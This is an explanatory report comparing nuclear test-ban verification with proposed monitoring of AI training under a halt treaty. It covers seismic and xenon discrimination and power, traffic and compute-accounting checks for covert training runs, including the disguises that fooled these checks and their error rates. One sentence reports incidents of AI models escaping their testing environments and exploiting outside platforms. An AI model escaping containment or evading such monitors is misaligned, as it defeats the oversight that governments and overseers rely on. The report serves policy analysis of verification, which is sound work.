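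Progress can also come in jumps, which would give monitors less warning than a steady trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body might not learn of such a discovery until somebody had used it.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. MIRI's draft counts these later stages, such as reinforcement learning, as training, and its limit of 10^23 FLOP for older models is meant to cover them. But researchers know much less about how capability grows with computation in these stages than in the main run, so it is hard to say how much 10^23 FLOP could improve a model. Experts also disagree about whether a compute threshold should cover the later stages, and whether it should cover the computation a model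 uses to answer questions.

The draft does not limit the computation used to run models. Writing in 2025, Scher and colleagues accepted that this works only if existing models are safe to run, because a halt that came after the first dangerous model would also have to control that model's use, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Those incidents were far less serious than the disasters MIRI has in mind, but they make it harder to assume that limiting new training would be enough.

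### The case for counting FLOP anyway

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently say what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, and by then the developer has the weights. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts, so a treaty can forbid the run in advance. Larger runs also tend to produce more capable models, and they cost more and need chips that outsiders can monitor. If Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP is roughly right, the leading companies still find enormous runs worth paying for, which would be unlikely if better algorithms could fully replace compute.

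A very large run is good evidence that somebody is building an advanced model, but a halt depends on inferring from the absence of such a run that nobody is, which is less reliable. MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well as training. Monitored runs could use only methods from an approved list. If the restrictions worked, the threefold yearly improvement would slow down and a limit in FLOP would remain effective for longer. But the restrictions would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, since an algorithm needs no building or power line. Scher and colleagues hope to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and point out that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

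### Who would change the limit, and in which direction?

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the run limit or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, agreed to keep it. Either government could therefore restore the old limit by doing nothing. A government that expected to gain from better algorithms would have a reason to do so.

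California's arrangement is slower. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on redefining which developers its law, SB 53, covers. The law's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledges that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. The governor's new recommendations include a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. This cap would apply to that kind of work regardless of how many FLOP it used.

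Sacks wants the limit to rise. In October he wrote that a bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The objection makes sense for a law about the leading companies, since their runs keep growing and the threshold has to grow too if it is to single them out. But a halt needs a limit that falls, because every year smaller runs become capable of producing the danger it is supposed to prevent. The number of firms that can afford such runs is part of the problem.

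The test ban's experts judged their detection threshold by asking what a state could gain from a hidden explosion of each size. The same reasoning can be applied to AI, but without comparable evidence. The National Academy of Sciences could draw on decades of tests to say what a state could gain from a 100-tonne explosion. MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model, and calls its own limit a gamble. It also gave little weight to whether monitors could enforce the limit.

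A halt would need a limit with an expiry date, rather than one fixed once like the 1974 treaty's 150 kilotons, and a rule for what happens if the parties cannot agree on the next limit. Lowering the limit each year unless both governments vote to keep it would be a better default than MIRI's, which returns to the old figure. Monitoring would also have to improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a system that can just detect a dangerous run today would have to detect one a ninth of the size in two years.

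## How do monitors tell a nuclear test from an earthquake?

Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes by their location, their depth and the mix of waves they send out. These checks can't separate a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, so monitors also search the air for radioactive gases and particles. Every check is sometimes wrong, so monitors rarely rely on only one.

### Location and depth

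Many earthquakes happen where a secret nuclear test would be hard to carry out. About 70 percent occur under the oceans, according to the National Academy of Sciences. To test there, a state would have to drill deep into the sea floor, which is too difficult in most places, or fire the device in the water, which would make an enormous noise. If underwater microphones pick up no such noise, analysts can class the event as an earthquake. On land, they also consider how common earthquakes are in the area. Most of Russia has almost none, so any event there attracts attention. Much of China has many, so analysts have many earlier records to compare with a new event.

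Depth can rule out an explosion too, because nobody can place a device far below the surface. The Academy gives the example of a rule that dismisses any event if analysts are confident it was more than 10 kilometres deep. To measure depth, analysts look for waves that first travelled upwards from the source and bounced off the surface. The deeper the source, the longer these echoes lag behind the direct P-wave. If the echoes are too faint to find, the depth may remain uncertain by many kilometres.

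### The mix of waves

In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger surface waves than an explosion's outward push. Seismologists therefore calculate a second magnitude, Ms, from the surface waves and compare it with the body-wave magnitude, mb. A shallow earthquake typically produces surface waves six to eight times as large as those from an explosion with the same mb, so its Ms is 0.8 to 0.9 higher. Below about magnitude 4, however, the surface waves are usually too weak for distant stations to record, so the comparison is of little use for many of the smaller explosions the network can detect.

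Some earthquakes also look like explosions. When one block of rock rides up over another in a shallow earthquake, the surface waves can be weak for the earthquake's size and the P-waves can be simple, like those from an explosion, according to *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025). The group, which works on seismic monitoring for the British government, also lists past cases in which seismologists mistook a Chinese explosion for an earthquake and signals from a local earthquake for a Pakistani explosion.

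For small events, analysts compare the sizes of P-waves and S-waves at high frequencies, using stations within about 1,600 kilometres. Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, tested this on 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions recorded by a station at Mudanjiang in north-east China. At 6 to 9 vibrations a second, the P-waves were on average 3.2 times as large as the S-waves for explosions and 0.6 times as large for earthquakes.

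They then combined the ratios at four frequencies into a single score, positive for explosions and negative for earthquakes. In their best version, the two groups' average scores were about 5.1 standard deviations apart, so a dividing line halfway between them is about 2.5 standard deviations from each average. Their error rate of 0.57 percent is the share of a bell curve that lies beyond that line. The score classified all 24 events correctly, but 24 events are far too few to confirm such a low rate directly.

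A formula that works at one station may also fail at another. When Kim and colleagues applied the Mudanjiang formula to records from a temporary network nearby, it classified all six earthquakes correctly but got two of the four explosions wrong. A formula based on the temporary network's own records classified about half the earthquakes recorded at Mudanjiang as explosions. The researchers blamed poor records and the small number of events.

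A more elaborate method tries to reconstruct the forces at the source. Ogden and colleagues applied it to North Korea's six announced tests, and at least half of each reconstructed source was an outward expansion. The method reconstructed five earthquakes in the region mainly as sliding, and a collapse at the test site as an inward movement. But when the researchers changed the frequency range, the collapse looked like an explosion. The method separated the three kinds of event only with suitable settings, which an analyst may not know in advance for a new event.

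Mining companies set off perhaps a few hundred explosions of magnitude 3 or more each year. Most consist of many small charges fired one after another to break up the rock, and high-frequency records can reveal the sequence. If a company fires a single large charge deep underground, seismologists cannot distinguish it from a small nuclear test.

### Radioactive gases and particles

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, including several radioactive forms of xenon. Xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape through cracks in the rock. It may leak out at once or seep out over weeks or months. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the amounts of its different forms as well as measuring the total. Xenon-135 loses half its radioactivity in about 9 hours and xenon-133 in about 5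 days. A high ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 therefore points to a recent release, and a very high one to an explosion.

The CTBTO grades its radioactivity measurements from 1 to 5, with 5 the most consistent with a possible nuclear explosion. According to the National Research Council, a few measurements a year reach level 5 without a nuclear explosion. Computer models can trace the wind back towards the source of the radioactivity, but they give only a rough location, so analysts usually combine it with a seismic location.

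Finding no xenon is much weaker evidence than finding some. The CTBTO calculated that a network of 39 xenon stations would have an average 88 percent chance of detecting a one-kiloton underground test within 14 days if a tenth of the xenon escaped promptly. A tester who sealed the tunnel well could let far less escape. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of about 0.9 kilotons, and xenon confirmed that it was nuclear. Its second, in 2009, was about five times larger, but no station found any xenon from it. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) suggests that North Korea had fired the device deeper and sealed the site better. Experts still accepted the 2009 explosion as nuclear because of its size and because the 2006 test had been nuclear.

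Radioactive particles are easier to contain underground than gases, but they spread widely after an open-air test. The same kind of calculation gave the network about a 97 percent chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion in the open air.

### Why most alarms would be false

About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and about 210 exceed magnitude 3. That makes roughly 77,000 a year above magnitude 3. A check that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of them would produce about 77 false alarms. Imagine that one state carries out one nuclear test that year, and that the check has a 90 percent chance of flagging it. The chance that any particular flagged event is the test is then:

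0.9 / (0.9 + 77) ≈ 1 percent

If Kim and colleagues' error rate of 0.57 percent held worldwide, it would lead to about 440 false alarms a year among 77,000 events. They set their dividing line as if explosions and earthquakes were equally likely. That may be reasonable for one event already under suspicion, but not for all the events in a year.

A second kind of evidence helps a lot if its errors are independent of those in the first. The table shows the results when analysts keep only the events that both checks flag.

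| Checks used | Real tests flagged per year | Innocent events flagged per year | Chance that a flagged event is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 0.9 | 77 | 1% |
| Second check flags 90% of tests and 1 in 100 innocent events | 0.81 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Second check flags 90% of tests and 1 in 1,000 innocent events | 0.81 | 0.077 | 91% |
| Second check flags 50% of tests and 1 in 100 innocent events | 0.45 | 0.77 | 37% |

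The last row better matches xenon monitoring, because many tests do not release detectable amounts of xenon. In that row, a second check that finds nothing only about halves the odds that the event was a test.

A second check adds little if it fails on the same earthquakes as the first. Two seismic checks could easily do so, since an unusual earthquake may look like an explosion in several ways at once. A check for radioactive xenon relies on a different physical process, so its false alarms should be unrelated to the earthquake's waves and should match an earthquake's time and place only by coincidence.

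The National Academy of Sciences reported that only one or two events a year had needed special study, partly because location and depth are enough to identify so many of them. Analysts can also ask for records from stations outside the IMS, but that takes time. Seismologists needed several months to identify a magnitude 2.5 event near Russia's test site on 31 December 1992 as a very small earthquake.

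### What the CTBTO screens out

The CTBTO's computers combine the stations' signals into three successive lists of events and finish the last within six hours of the first recording, according to its *Waveform data processing and analysis*. Analysts then check the events by hand and publish a reviewed bulletin. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues at the CTBTO's data centre count 760,000 events in 25 years of these bulletins, or about 83 a day.

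A program then tries to screen out events that are clearly natural or otherwise not nuclear. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, also at the CTBTO, expect it to dismiss about 32 percent of them. It does not consider another 35 percent, because their magnitude is below 3.5, and it lacks enough data to judge 19 percent. The remaining 14 percent are checked but not dismissed. The "screened" bulletin that member states receive still contains about two-thirds of the events, nearly all of them presumably not nuclear tests. The magnitude cut-off also exempts from screening explosions of up to about 110 tonnes in hard rock that transmits seismic waves well, and up to about 280 tonnes in hard rock that transmits them poorly.

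Member states have to judge the remaining events themselves, but they can ask the CTBTO for a special analysis that includes records from outside the network. The CTBTO sends the result to every member. Governments can still disagree about the same records, or take months to reach a conclusion.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the CTBT, a seismic event of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya. The prototype data centre, a forerunner of the one in Vienna, located it automatically within about an hour. The nearest monitoring array, in northern Norway, was out of service, but other stations placed the event under the Kara Sea. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) gives the distance from the test site as 130 kilometres.

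The case for an earthquake was strong. Richards and Kim (1997) pointed out in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that every plausible model of the Earth's structure put the event at sea, where the water was about 400 metres deep. They also compared it with a Soviet nuclear test of 1990, using records from a station in northern Finland. S-waves fall further behind P-waves the farther they travel, and the gap was about eight seconds longer in 1997 than in 1990, so the event must have been farther from the station than the test site was, by about 80 kilometres on their estimate. Its P-waves were weak compared with its S-waves, as in an earthquake, and a smaller shock followed about four hours later. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but any that followed a small explosion at Novaya Zemlya would have been too weak to detect.

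American officials nevertheless said at the end of August that the event had "explosive characteristics", and some still called it unresolved in late September. The CIA took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, and still did not say whether the event was an earthquake. By then President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate, and its critics were using the event as evidence that nobody could verify it. Richards and Kim concluded the opposite, that seismologists could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3 or lower. They blamed the confusion on how the US government handled technical advice. The Pentagon had even withdrawn permission for the data centre's director to present its findings at a research meeting.

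Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, noted that the standard data did not determine the event's depth well, and assembled a larger set of records to examine whether it could have been an underwater explosion. Either way, the event was well away from the test site, so the original suspicion of an underground test at Novaya Zemlya was wrong.

### Lop Nor, February 2022

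An event of magnitude 4.8 occurred near China's Lop Nor test site on 27 February 2022. An explosion of that magnitude there would have had a yield of about 3 kilotons, according to the formula for past Chinese tests. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk placed the event about 25 kilometres north-west of the site's tunnels and 20 to 25 kilometres underground (*The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, 2022). Echoes recorded in Alaska supported the depth estimate.

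The movement at the source also fitted an earthquake in which one block of rock rides up over another. That kind of movement can make a shallow earthquake resemble an explosion, but this one was far too deep for a nuclear test. Its waves also looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the area than those of Chinese tests. Ogden and colleagues cite an earlier earthquake near Lop Nor, in March 2003, as a harder case in which the usual screening criteria were inconclusive.

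Because the event was magnitude 4.8, many stations recorded it well, and seismologists could check its location, depth and source movement separately. The evidence makes a hidden test very unlikely. The two events in June 2020 that later led to an American accusation against China were far smaller.

### North Korea, May 2010

De Geer initially relied on radioactivity to claim that North Korea carried out a small nuclear test in May 2010. No seismologist had reported a suspicious event at that point. On 13 May, a South Korean station near the border measured about four times as much radioactivity from xenon-135 as from xenon-133. A power reactor would give a ratio of 0.3 to 0.5. Because the ratio falls quickly, it must have been much higher a few days earlier.

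Stations on Okinawa in Japan and at Ussuriysk in Russia also found barium-140 or its decay product, lanthanum-140. Barium is a solid and should have stayed underground, but barium-140 forms from xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of about 14 seconds. De Geer argued that the gas must have escaped within seconds and decayed into barium in the air, which would require an explosion. A reactor accident would also have released iodine and other substances that the stations did not find. De Geer dated the explosion to 11 May, give or take about a day, from the ratio of lanthanum to barium, which rises at a known rate. *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (Wright, 2013) used weather models to examine whether winds could have carried the material from possible sources to the stations.

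Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, searched the Mudanjiang records from the five days De Geer originally proposed. They used the waves from known North Korean tests as templates and looked for weaker copies. According to State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site, the records for one of the days showed noise from traffic and machinery but no sign of an explosion. The group concluded that no explosion larger than about one tonne, in firm contact with the rock, took place near the test site on those days. This limit is far lower than in routine monitoring because the group knew the time and place to search and the wave pattern to expect.

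In 2015 two other seismologists, Zhang and Wen, reported a tiny event of magnitude 1.44 on 12 May, about nine minutes after the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. Zhang and Wen called it a nuclear explosion of about 2.9 tonnes, with an uncertainty of only 0.8 tonnes. Kim and colleagues agreed that the event was real. They had found matching signals at five stations, and they multiplied the chances of a coincidence at each to get a chance of about one in 77 billion that all five were false. But the event's waves looked like an earthquake's. They placed it 4 to 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test, and considered the yield estimate much too precise even if the event had been an explosion.

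This result is less certain because their formula had missed some explosions at other stations. But it correctly classified the 2006 and 2009 nuclear tests on records from the network they used for the 2010 event. It also gave the same answer for the 2010 event when they applied it to Zhang and Wen's measurements. They said the event was apparently an earthquake but did not call the evidence rigorous.

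The radioactivity still needs an explanation. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, argued in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015) that the evidence was a set of coincidences like those anyone could collect for a randomly chosen day. With dozens of stations taking measurements all year, some odd readings will occur close together. De Geer replied, also on 38 North (2015), that newer data had strengthened the case. Lewis's objection is more convincing for the xenon than for the barium, which the two stations had otherwise recorded only after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011. The seismic evidence makes an ordinary underground test of more than about a tonne near the known site very unlikely, but it does not explain where the barium came from. Kim and colleagues wrote that such a conflict between seismic and radioactive evidence could justify requesting an on-site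 inspection.

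## What signs would show that a data centre is training a large model?

Training a large model differs from other computing in details such as the rhythm in which the chips draw power, how much data they exchange and which calculations they perform. Monitors can measure most of these details only inside the building, with the operator's consent. A large training run uses a great deal of energy, most of which leaves the building as heat, but a data centre that only answers customers' questions gives off heat too. An underground nuclear explosion, by contrast, sends waves through the Earth whether or not the tester cooperates.

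### Six kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys what monitors could use, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews. The table combines that survey with more recent experiments.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | How many AI chips exist and who has them | What the chips are doing | Chip makers and owners |
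| Satellite and heat images | Where there are large, hot buildings | What is running inside, and well-hidden sites | Nobody's |
| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and often what kind of work it is | Which model they are working on, and how large the run is | The operator's |
| Network traffic | How much data groups of chips exchange | Training within a single group | The operator's |
| Chip logs and partial re-running | Which code and data produced a declared result | Work that the operator left out | The operator's, with access to confidential material |
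| Whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Projects confined to a few loyal people | The employees', and ideally the employer's |

Evidence that can be gathered without consent reveals the least about what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite and heat images as a supplement, because an operator could disguise a data centre or build it underground. Hiding it would involve more builders and suppliers, though, and any of them might disclose it. Intelligence agencies can also gather evidence without consent, but other countries would find it hard to check.

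*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make AI chips and a developer could spread a run over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to find.

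Whistleblowers could report almost any kind of violation, and many people would be in a position to notice one. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees on short visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. They still say it is unclear how effective such programmes would be, since a government could restrict the work to people it trusts. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs.

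The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. A chip could keep a signed record of the code and data it used, and inspectors could compare that record with what the operator had declared. Today's chips are probably not secure enough for this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that current chips provide little trustworthy data about their own activity and that a well-resourced owner can modify them. Replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of four million H100s at about $120 billion.

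### How compute accounting works

Inspectors do not have to catch a banned run in progress. In compute accounting, they add up all the work that a data centre could have done, subtract the work they can explain, and ask whether the remainder would be enough for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues describe versions of the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The operator declares every job, including its code, its data, its results and the chip-hours it used.
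2. Inspectors work out the total number of chip-hours at the site, for example by counting the chips and putting an electricity meter on each server.
3. They choose parts of the declared jobs at random and re-run them on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the operator probably did the work. Inspectors need further tests as well, because an operator might be able to fake results that pass this one.
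4. They calculate how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken.
5. They subtract that number from the total. If the remainder is too small for a run above the limit, the site passes.

The calculation in step 4 could easily lead to disputes, because it depends on the utilisation the inspectors assume. Suppose an honest company runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, which comes to 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspectors think a competent company would reach 50 percent, they will calculate that the declared jobs needed only 5.8 million. The missing 1.4 million chip-hours would be enough for a run of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. If the inspectors assume 40 percent instead, a dishonest company that reaches 50 percent could hide a run of that size without leaving a gap in its accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming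 a high but realistic utilisation and helping honest companies to reach it.

Inspectors could also estimate a site's total computation from its electricity use, but this is a weak check because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the energy per operation changed by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by nearly two with the values of the numbers. If inspectors allow for operations that use a lot of energy and the site runs ones that use less, it can use the spare electricity for undeclared work.

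In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chips could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work might use a faster format. This is an upper limit, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Giving the inspectors more information, including the chance to re-run the declared work under known conditions, reduced the worst case to 0.059. That is close to the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach by auditing companies' accounts. At a large company, a 6 percent error would still leave room for a run far above MIRI's limit.

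Compute accounting is therefore better suited to detecting larger violations. Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would reach MIRI's limit in about one month.

### Recognising training by its power use

Power readings are more useful for identifying what kind of job the chips are doing. The update to the model's weights at the end of each training step causes a brief dip in power, which doesn't occur when chips run a finished model (inference). In a large cluster, the chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls at the same rate.

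Four papers from 2026 report tests of software that looks for such patterns. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips' own sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. Kimpson, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe and chip but made longer recordings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the electricity meter of a whole data centre.

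| Source | Data | Training detected | False alarms | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.9% | 3.06% | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% of ordinary recordings classified correctly | Part of the remaining 3% | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of windows detected |
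| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 1% of windows | 27% of windows detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

These results are better than earlier work suggested. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell from power use what kind of work computers were doing if a government was trying to deceive the monitors. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and the most effective one in the simulated data centre required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

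However, the high detection rates depend on favourable conditions. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can tamper with the chips' sensors, which today's hardware cannot guarantee. Their software detected every kind of disguise it had already seen, and the low figures in the table are for disguises it had not seen. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to design their own model of inference and have not checked it against real data, so the false-alarm rate at a real data centre could be quite different.

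Kimpson's method is unusual because the software learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags everything else. Inspectors do not have to anticipate every disguise, but the recordings must be complete and honestly made. In one test, the recordings covered permitted work unevenly. The software missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working. Seismologists face the same problem with a broken station. Kimpson recommends running known training jobs from time to time to check that the monitor reacts. These jobs must resemble training that somebody might hide, because a faulty monitor can still detect obvious training.

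The single alarm in 8.8 hours is also weak evidence of a low alarm rate, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. There were no alarms while it was serving users, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips, unless the monitors combined the readings.

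### MIRI's prototype of a traffic limit

Monitors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the data that passes between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange data, whereas separate copies of a finished model can serve users without exchanging any. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype built under the supervision of a MIRI researcher. It estimates that each group must exchange about 10^11 bytes a second to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, but only about 10^6 to serve users.

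Their test cluster was much smaller, with two servers of two A100s each and an ordinary 100-gigabit network link between them. They trained two language models on it, the larger with 8 billion weights, and then ran finished models that generated text, images and video.

Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text generation averaged around 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. The researchers describe this gap as roughly an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it is about 3,000-fold. They propose a limit of one megabyte a second, which all three kinds of inference stayed under once the model had loaded.

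At that speed, it would have taken nearly four months to transfer the more than 10 terabytes sent between the servers in one of their training runs. They also tried a training method that exchanges data much less often. It cut the total to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the training because the data was sent in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. They consider further progress in such methods the main threat to the idea.

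Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the prototype's weaknesses. It runs as software on the operator's own servers, so the operator could easily fake the readings. It takes a reading only every 15 seconds. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, so lawful users would need an exception. They did not test scientific computing or reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference and may need less traffic than ordinary training. They chose the limit from the results of a few jobs and did not measure an error rate.

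A traffic limit also does not prevent training within a group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. If these were H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 230 days without sending any data outside the group. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing such a slow run, but they would need evidence other than traffic between groups.

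### Lawful work that looks like training

Several kinds of lawful work can set off these alarms. When a chatbot receives a long question, the chips first process the whole text at once, which loads them much more heavily than writing the answer. Kimpson tested two versions of the software that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One classified every recording of this stage as training. The other misclassified only 2.4 percent of them, but it detected none of the best-hidden training. An inspector could not have known in advance from the software which version to trust.

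Kimpson and colleagues warn that, at the level of a whole building, servers dedicated to reading questions or processing large batches of text overnight could produce a rhythm like that of training. Some scientific programs and the circuits that regulate a chip's power could also do so.

Kimpson's method flags everything that the operator has not declared, which makes scientific computing a particular problem. His monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. That is correct if operators must declare everything, but such an alarm is not evidence of training. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators run non-AI work on other types of chip or let inspectors examine the code.

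The hardest case is training that the agreement allows, such as the smaller runs that MIRI's draft permits. All four power studies test whether chips are training at all, or doing something undeclared, and none measures the size of the run. An alarm would be a serious sign of a violation at a site whose operator had promised to do no training, but inspectors would expect alarms at a site with permission for small runs. They would have to go back to the accounts to find out whether a run there had exceeded the limit.

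### How many alarms would be false?

Seismologists have to find a rare explosion among about 77,000 events a year above magnitude 3. There are far fewer large data centres than earthquakes, but each is busy all the time. If monitors judged each of 500 sites every five minutes, they would make about 53 million judgements a year, and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce more than 500,000 false alarms.

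A training run lasts much longer than an explosion, though, so monitors can wait for evidence to build up. A three-day run covers 864 five-minute windows. In their simulation, Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows from each day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. They got three false alarms in 2,000 days without training. At the 0.1 percent rate, monitors who ran this test every day at 500 sites could expect about 180 false alarms a year. If one site broke the rules, any given alarm would have about a 0.5 percent chance of being the real one, no better than for a single seismic check.

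That calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. But a site that processes large batches of text every night might set off the alarm every night, and watching it for longer would only make the monitors more confident in the wrong answer. Inspectors do have one advantage over seismologists, which is that data centres stay where they are. Once inspectors learn why a site keeps triggering alarms, they can allow for it, and would then mainly need to investigate when the lawful work changed. They would need to keep their record of innocent causes confidential, because an operator who knew it could try to make training look like one of them.

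### Are the sensors independent?

Test-ban monitoring combines several independent sensors, an approach that carries over only partly to AI. Seismometers and air samplers work well together because an earthquake that resembles an explosion does not release xenon, and because most stations are outside the country they monitor. Power meters, traffic counters and chip logs all depend on access to the same building, so an operator who can tamper with one may be able to tamper with the others.

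A power meter and a traffic counter may also raise false alarms for the same reason. Chips working in step on a lawful job could produce both a regular rhythm in the power supply and heavy network traffic. None of these experiments tested whether the same lawful jobs set off both alarms. Until somebody does, inspectors should treat the two instruments more like a pair of seismometers, which the same earthquake can set off, than like a seismometer and an air sampler.

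Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people, and think each could eventually verify compliance alone. The case for independence is strongest between the technical layers and the human ones. An employee can report a secret project even if a meter is miscalibrated, and chip supply records can reveal missing chips even if every known site passes its checks. But Baker and colleagues also expect that evaders could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially, and they call the reliability of the human layers unclear. Test-ban monitors can state their network's detection threshold for a given region and probability. For AI, the published error rates come from individual chips, small clusters and simulations, so nobody can yet calculate how well the combined layers would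 work.

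## How well does an underground cavity hide a nuclear explosion?

Published detection limits of 20 to 200 tonnes assume that the device is in close contact with the rock. Setting it off in a large underground cavity puts much less pressure on the rock, so the seismic waves are weaker. This is called decoupling, and experts have argued since 1959 about how large a test it could hide.

In an ordinary underground test, the explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. If the pressure on the walls is low enough, the rock gives slightly and springs back without breaking. The explosion is then fully decoupled. It still produces seismic waves, but a larger cavity would not weaken them further. An explosion too powerful for its cavity damages the walls and is only partly decoupled.

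The decoupling factor measures how much the cavity helps:

decoupling factor = actual yield / apparent yield

The apparent yield is what an analyst would calculate from the seismic waves, assuming the device was in contact with the rock. With a decoupling factor of 70, a 700-tonne test would look like a 10-tonne one. If magnitude rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in yield (B = 1.0), a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85.

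### An idea from 1959

Albert Latter and three colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the method in March 1959, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a test ban in Geneva. According to the Caltech magazine Engineering and Science, the monitoring system proposed at the time could deal with underground explosions only above about 5 to 20 kilotons. A decoupling factor of just 10 would have raised that limit to between 50 and 200 kilotons.

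In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, James Killian, President Eisenhower's first science adviser, urged his successor to explain the "Latter Hole," a cavity meant to muffle a nuclear explosion, fully at Geneva and to propose experiments to measure its effect. Killian doubted that any experiment without a nuclear explosion would convince people. In 1960, Time magazine reported that leading U.S. experts had told Congress that concealment was "fast outstripping the infant science of detection." The arms control specialist Pierce Corden recounts that by 1962 the United States was insisting on seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and on inspections of suspicious events. The talks failed to produce a complete test ban.

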